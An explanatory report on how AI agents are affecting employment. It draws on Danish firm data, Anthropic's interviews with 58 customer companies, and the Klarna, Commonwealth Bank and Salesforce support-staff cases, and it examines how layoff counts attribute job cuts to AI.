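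The Danish study will be hard to repeat for firms that adopt agents now. In 2023, only 15% of the surveyed firms used AI, so there were plenty of non-users to compare them with. Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts the share at 59% today, and the firms that still don't use AI are probably unusual in other ways.

Several of the studies agree that where employment or postings fall, firms recruit less, wages hold steady, and experienced staff are largely unaffected. Firms' cuts to freelance spending fit this pattern, because firms can also stop using freelancers without dismissing anyone. The drop in recruitment also helps explain why nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firm, since executives remember redundancies more easily than unfilled posts.

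### Whether substitution waits for a recession

AI's small effects on employment in a growing economy may be a poor guide to its effects in a shrinking one. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, argues that job losses from automation have historically been "quite cyclical". In this view, firms learn to work with fewer people during good years but don't cut jobs until sales fall.

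Firms have sensible reasons to wait for a recession before reorganising and cutting jobs. Reorganising a department disrupts its work, which loses the firm the most money when it has plenty of orders. Redundancies cost money and damage morale, and a manager whose budget is growing has little reason to choose who should go. In a recession, orders are scarce, the firm has to cut costs anyway, and staff expect bad news.

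The lasting effect on jobs would appear in the recovery. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims staff and keeps them all while business is good, although agents could do the work of 20. Then claims fall by 15%, and it cuts 32 jobs because agents and 68 people can handle the remaining work. When claims recover, it rehires only 12 people because agents do the work of the other 20. Statistics would still record all 32 losses as part of the recession.

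Some US industries may already have spare capacity. In the information sector, output rose by 35% between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026 while employment fell by 10%, so output per job rose by 50%. But the change began in 2022, when interest rates were rising and agents did not yet exist, and some of the fall in employment probably reversed over-hiring during the pandemic. Goldman Sachs estimates that the three-month shortfall in the industries most exposed to AI was only about 10,000 jobs relative to their long-run trend, and new jobs building data centres and other AI facilities roughly offset it.

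The United States has not yet had the downturn that would test the argument. In September the labour economist Guy Berger wrote that the recovery in the job market had regained some momentum (Berger, 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*).

The pattern may not repeat with agents. Past automation often meant buying machines, and a firm that had bought one had a strong reason to use it in place of staff once sales fell. A firm can start or stop using an agent in any month, without a large purchase, so it has less reason to wait for a crisis before replacing staff. It can also shrink in good years by not replacing people who leave, as the small Danish adopters may have done. Wages could also matter, because a recession makes it easier to hire people cheaply and so reduces the saving from an agent. This effect is small when the agent's computing costs only a few per cent of the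 wage.

A recession would also make AI's effect harder to measure, because exposed industries such as software and finance often lose jobs in downturns for other reasons. A better test would come a year or two later, at firms whose sales had recovered. If those that used agents had rehired noticeably fewer people than similar firms that didn't, Briggs would have been right.

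## Companies' own accounts of cuts, slower hiring and rehiring

### What 58 of Anthropic's customers reported

Payroll records can show that a firm stopped hiring, but not why. Managers can give a reason, but they may be wrong or have a commercial interest in giving it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies about how AI was changing their work. The companies ranged from century-old manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies to start-ups built around AI.

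Anthropic sells the product it was asking about, and all 58 companies are its customers, so a company that had tried Claude and given it up would not be in the sample. As Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the researchers chose companies for their variety, not to represent the economy. They also kept the interviews anonymous, which should have made people franker about job cuts.

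The counts below come from *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) and *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (Huxiu, 2026). One company can appear in several rows.

| What people at the company described | Companies, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Hiring less because of AI | about two-thirds |
| Hiring more because of AI, mainly to introduce it | 10 |
| Cutting work done by contractors | 9 |
| Pushing out staff who refused to use AI | 5 |
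| Automating a position completely and laying someone off | 2 |

About a third of the reductions in hiring came from not replacing people who resigned. Most of the rest came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. This matches the employment records, where any decline in staff at firms that adopt AI comes from recruiting less.

Jobs that a company never created are hard to count. On average, six start-ups estimated that they would need four times as many staff without AI. By that estimate, a start-up with ten employees avoided hiring thirty more. But if it could never have paid forty people, AI made its ten jobs possible without removing any.

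Contractors, especially those abroad, lost work sooner than employees did. One financial company dropped more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. An executive who had dismissed a foreign design firm told the researchers that AI was faster, better and cheaper. Ending a contract usually costs less than laying off an employee. It also doesn't count as a US layoff, so the small number of layoffs understates how many people lost work.

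### Automation from above, experiments from below

At some companies, managers chose which work to automate and told staff to use the new system. One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and expected it to double each reviewer's output, which would let the company cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. The tool worked, but managers struggled to persuade reviewers to take on twice as many documents. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers considered giving reviewers gift cards to get them to work faster.

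Rewarding speed could easily make the checking worse. The fast reviewers may be good at using the tool, or they may be approving documents without reading them. The company can't tell which from the time per document, and would have to plant known errors to find out.

Top-down automation also depends on the employees whose jobs it threatens, because their expertise is needed to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating to building their own coffin.

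Elsewhere, employees experimented on their own. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built software to monitor filtration. Faisal reports that about 80% of roughly 100 such programs automated something people had done by hand, like updating a spreadsheet. But someone has to maintain these programs. The operations director of a large law firm gave up building a recruitment tracker because a ready-made one cost only $30 to $100 a month.

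Employees who find a faster method may also keep it to themselves. One executive discovered that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A paralegal who wrote better letters with AI refused to tell the firm's partners how. If this is common, some executives see no productivity gain at their firms because their staff are hiding it.

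The uses that respondents rated most valuable often involved reorganising work. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others made one salesperson responsible for a customer from first contact to after-sales service. The link between reorganisation and value is only a correlation, and companies are more likely to reorganise around a tool that already works. Managers who have just redesigned a department may also be biased in its favour.

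### Clients and checking

At a construction company, a project manager used to phone every site each morning and write a daily progress report for clients. An agent now does this, and the manager uses the time to talk to clients about the more important problems on their projects.

An equipment maker could easily have used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them. An AI agent might have answered those customers' questions too, but the company evidently didn't want to sell a product without human support.

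Checking AI output was a common difficulty. One company's chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Some companies used the name "Claude grenades" for long AI-written messages that heavy users sent to colleagues. The sender spends seconds on the message, but the recipient may need 15 minutes to work out what it means, so the work of checking shifts to another department.

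A law firm worried that junior lawyers who no longer drafted documents would never learn to judge a draft, so it now has junior and senior lawyers revise AI drafts together. This takes some of a senior lawyer's time today, but protects the firm's future ability to catch mistakes.

Reviewing agents' output is also a bottleneck at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half the working week. The junior share of the company's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), and about a third of machine learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

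The number of juniors probably rose even though their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, because the company tripled in size within a year. If the technical staff also tripled, a team of 100 with 21 juniors would have become a team of 300 with 42. Few other companies are growing fast enough to employ more juniors after such a fall in their share.

### Klarna: people return, and the AI does more

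The best-known cases of replacement are in customer support. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff and expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that the average time to solve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two.

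Staff can't have spent all 11 minutes working on each chat. At that length, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of the 700 staff, far more than a full-time job. Staff must have handled several chats at once, or the assistant must have taken the quickest ones. A firm that valued each automated chat at 11 minutes of wages would overstate its saving almost fourfold.

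In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a small trial in which people answered customers remotely and on flexible hours. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

Klarna kept using the assistant, however, and added human agents for customers who wanted or needed them. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

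Siemiatkowski's account is that Klarna brought people back because of quality and the impression it made on customers. This is compatible with the earlier claim about satisfaction if the problems were in a minority of difficult cases. For example, if customers rated support 4.5 out of 5 and the rating fell to 3.5 for the hardest tenth of cases, the average would drop by only 0.1. Klarna also had reason to present both decisions favourably, since it was preparing to go public, which it did in September 2025.

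### Commonwealth Bank: a wrong forecast

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone lines. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

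The bank reversed the decision in August. It apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant factors when deciding whether it needed the jobs. The 45 employees could keep their positions, move to another part of the bank or leave.

The fall of 2,000 calls a week that the bank reported was too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. At ten minutes per call, those calls would take about 333 hours, the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. To replace 45 people, the bot would have had to take over calls averaging 51 minutes each. The staff may have had other duties, but in that case a fall in calls was an even weaker reason to cut their jobs.

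The bank therefore misjudged how much work would remain. The case provides little evidence about the quality of the bot, which may have handled simple calls well. The union also mattered, because without staff who could report what was happening on the phones and a tribunal to hear them, the bank might have covered the shortage with overtime and never admitted an error.

### Salesforce: a smaller support team

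Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in a podcast interview in late summer 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". AI agents were handling about half of its conversations with customers. Benioff also said customers were about as satisfied with the agents as with people.

Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support staff into sales, professional services and other work, and had stopped replacing support engineers who left, so the reduction of 4,000 doesn't mean it dismissed 4,000 people.

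Lower labour cost best explains this outcome, and Salesforce has not announced a reversal. Conditions were favourable because its customers ask about software that the company makes and has already documented in detail. Salesforce also sells the same agents to other companies, so each job it cuts from its own support team helps to advertise them.

In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models and that the company was relying more on fixed rules to make its agents predictable. That suggests the agents had reliability problems, but Salesforce responded by changing the software rather than rehiring the support staff.

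### How a layoff comes to be attributed to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It collects employers' announcements and records the reasons they give. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) cites Challenger's figure of more than 100,000 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2026.

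By the end of November, employers had attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was 21% of all announced cuts, and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Total announced cuts fell 41% from a year earlier, so AI's share grew partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. The AI cuts averaged about 13,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

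A single announcement can greatly change the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. In November, the Ohio-based consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced plans to cut its product supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. AI was one of its stated reasons, according to *Human Resources Director*. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and 15,790 in Ohio, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both increases, and could account for much of the AI total too. If the company keeps to its plan, those jobs will disappear over four years.

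In its published categories, Challenger also seems to assign each job cut a single reason. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs both because sales are falling and because agents can do some of the work, Challenger may count all 1,000 as AI cuts, or none.

An employer can truthfully cite AI as a reason for job cuts even when no agent has taken over any work. It may be acting on a forecast, as the Commonwealth Bank did, or cutting payroll to fund AI. Ma writes in Fortune that some companies began laying people off before they invested heavily in AI, to free up capital for it.

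Companies have reasons to overstate AI's role in job cuts. Managers who have spent heavily on AI face pressure to show a return, and cutting payroll is the quickest way to show one. Explaining layoffs as a gain in efficiency also sounds better to investors than admitting to overhiring or losing customers. But Ma and colleagues found that the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero, although shares in some companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped.

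Other companies have reasons not to mention AI when they explain job cuts. Staff who expect to lose their jobs won't help to train an agent, a union may contest the decision, and clients may ask for a lower price. A company that hires less doesn't have to give a reason because, as Neely points out, a hiring freeze needs no announcement.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of about 160 companies had said yes. Either companies exaggerate AI's role to investors or they conceal it from the state, and the forms can't show which.

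### Counting the firms that rehire

In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, 39% of business leaders said their organisation had made people redundant because of AI. Of those, 55%, or about 21% of all the leaders, thought some of the decisions had been wrong. Cases like the Commonwealth Bank's have led to claims that most companies regret replacing people with AI, and this survey is the usual source for those claims.

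A leader who regrets a redundancy may not have rehired anyone, and may regret only one redundancy out of fifty. Orgvue's 39% figure is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Only two of the 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews had automated a position and laid someone off, and more than nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firms. Orgvue's respondents may have counted any reorganisation that involved AI. Orgvue also benefits if employers believe their workforce planning is poor.

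Visier, another workforce software company, examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of people who had been laid off later returned to the same employer. This figure measures actual rehiring rather than how employers felt, but it covers layoffs for every reason and counts only people who returned to their old employer. It would exclude the 45 Commonwealth Bank employees if they never left, and Klarna's new agents, who had not worked there before. It would also exclude the new hires if a company dismissed a support team in Ohio and hired another in Manila.

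News reports can't show how often companies reverse these decisions, because a reversal makes a better story than an agent that keeps working. Suppose 300 companies replace staff with AI and 15 of them, or 5%, reverse the decision. If journalists cover 12 of the reversals and 30 of the other 285 companies, a reader will see 12 reversals in 42 cases and conclude that 29% of replacements fail. News reports could also understate the share of reversals, since companies can stop hiring and later rehire without announcing either.

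Individual cases are still good evidence of how replacement goes wrong. The Commonwealth Bank cut jobs before it knew how much work was left, and Klarna brought people back while automating more. To find out how often either happens, researchers could take every company that announced AI-related cuts in one quarter and track the affected teams for two years, including contractors and staff abroad. They could start with the announcements Challenger collects, although these leave out companies that simply stopped hiring.
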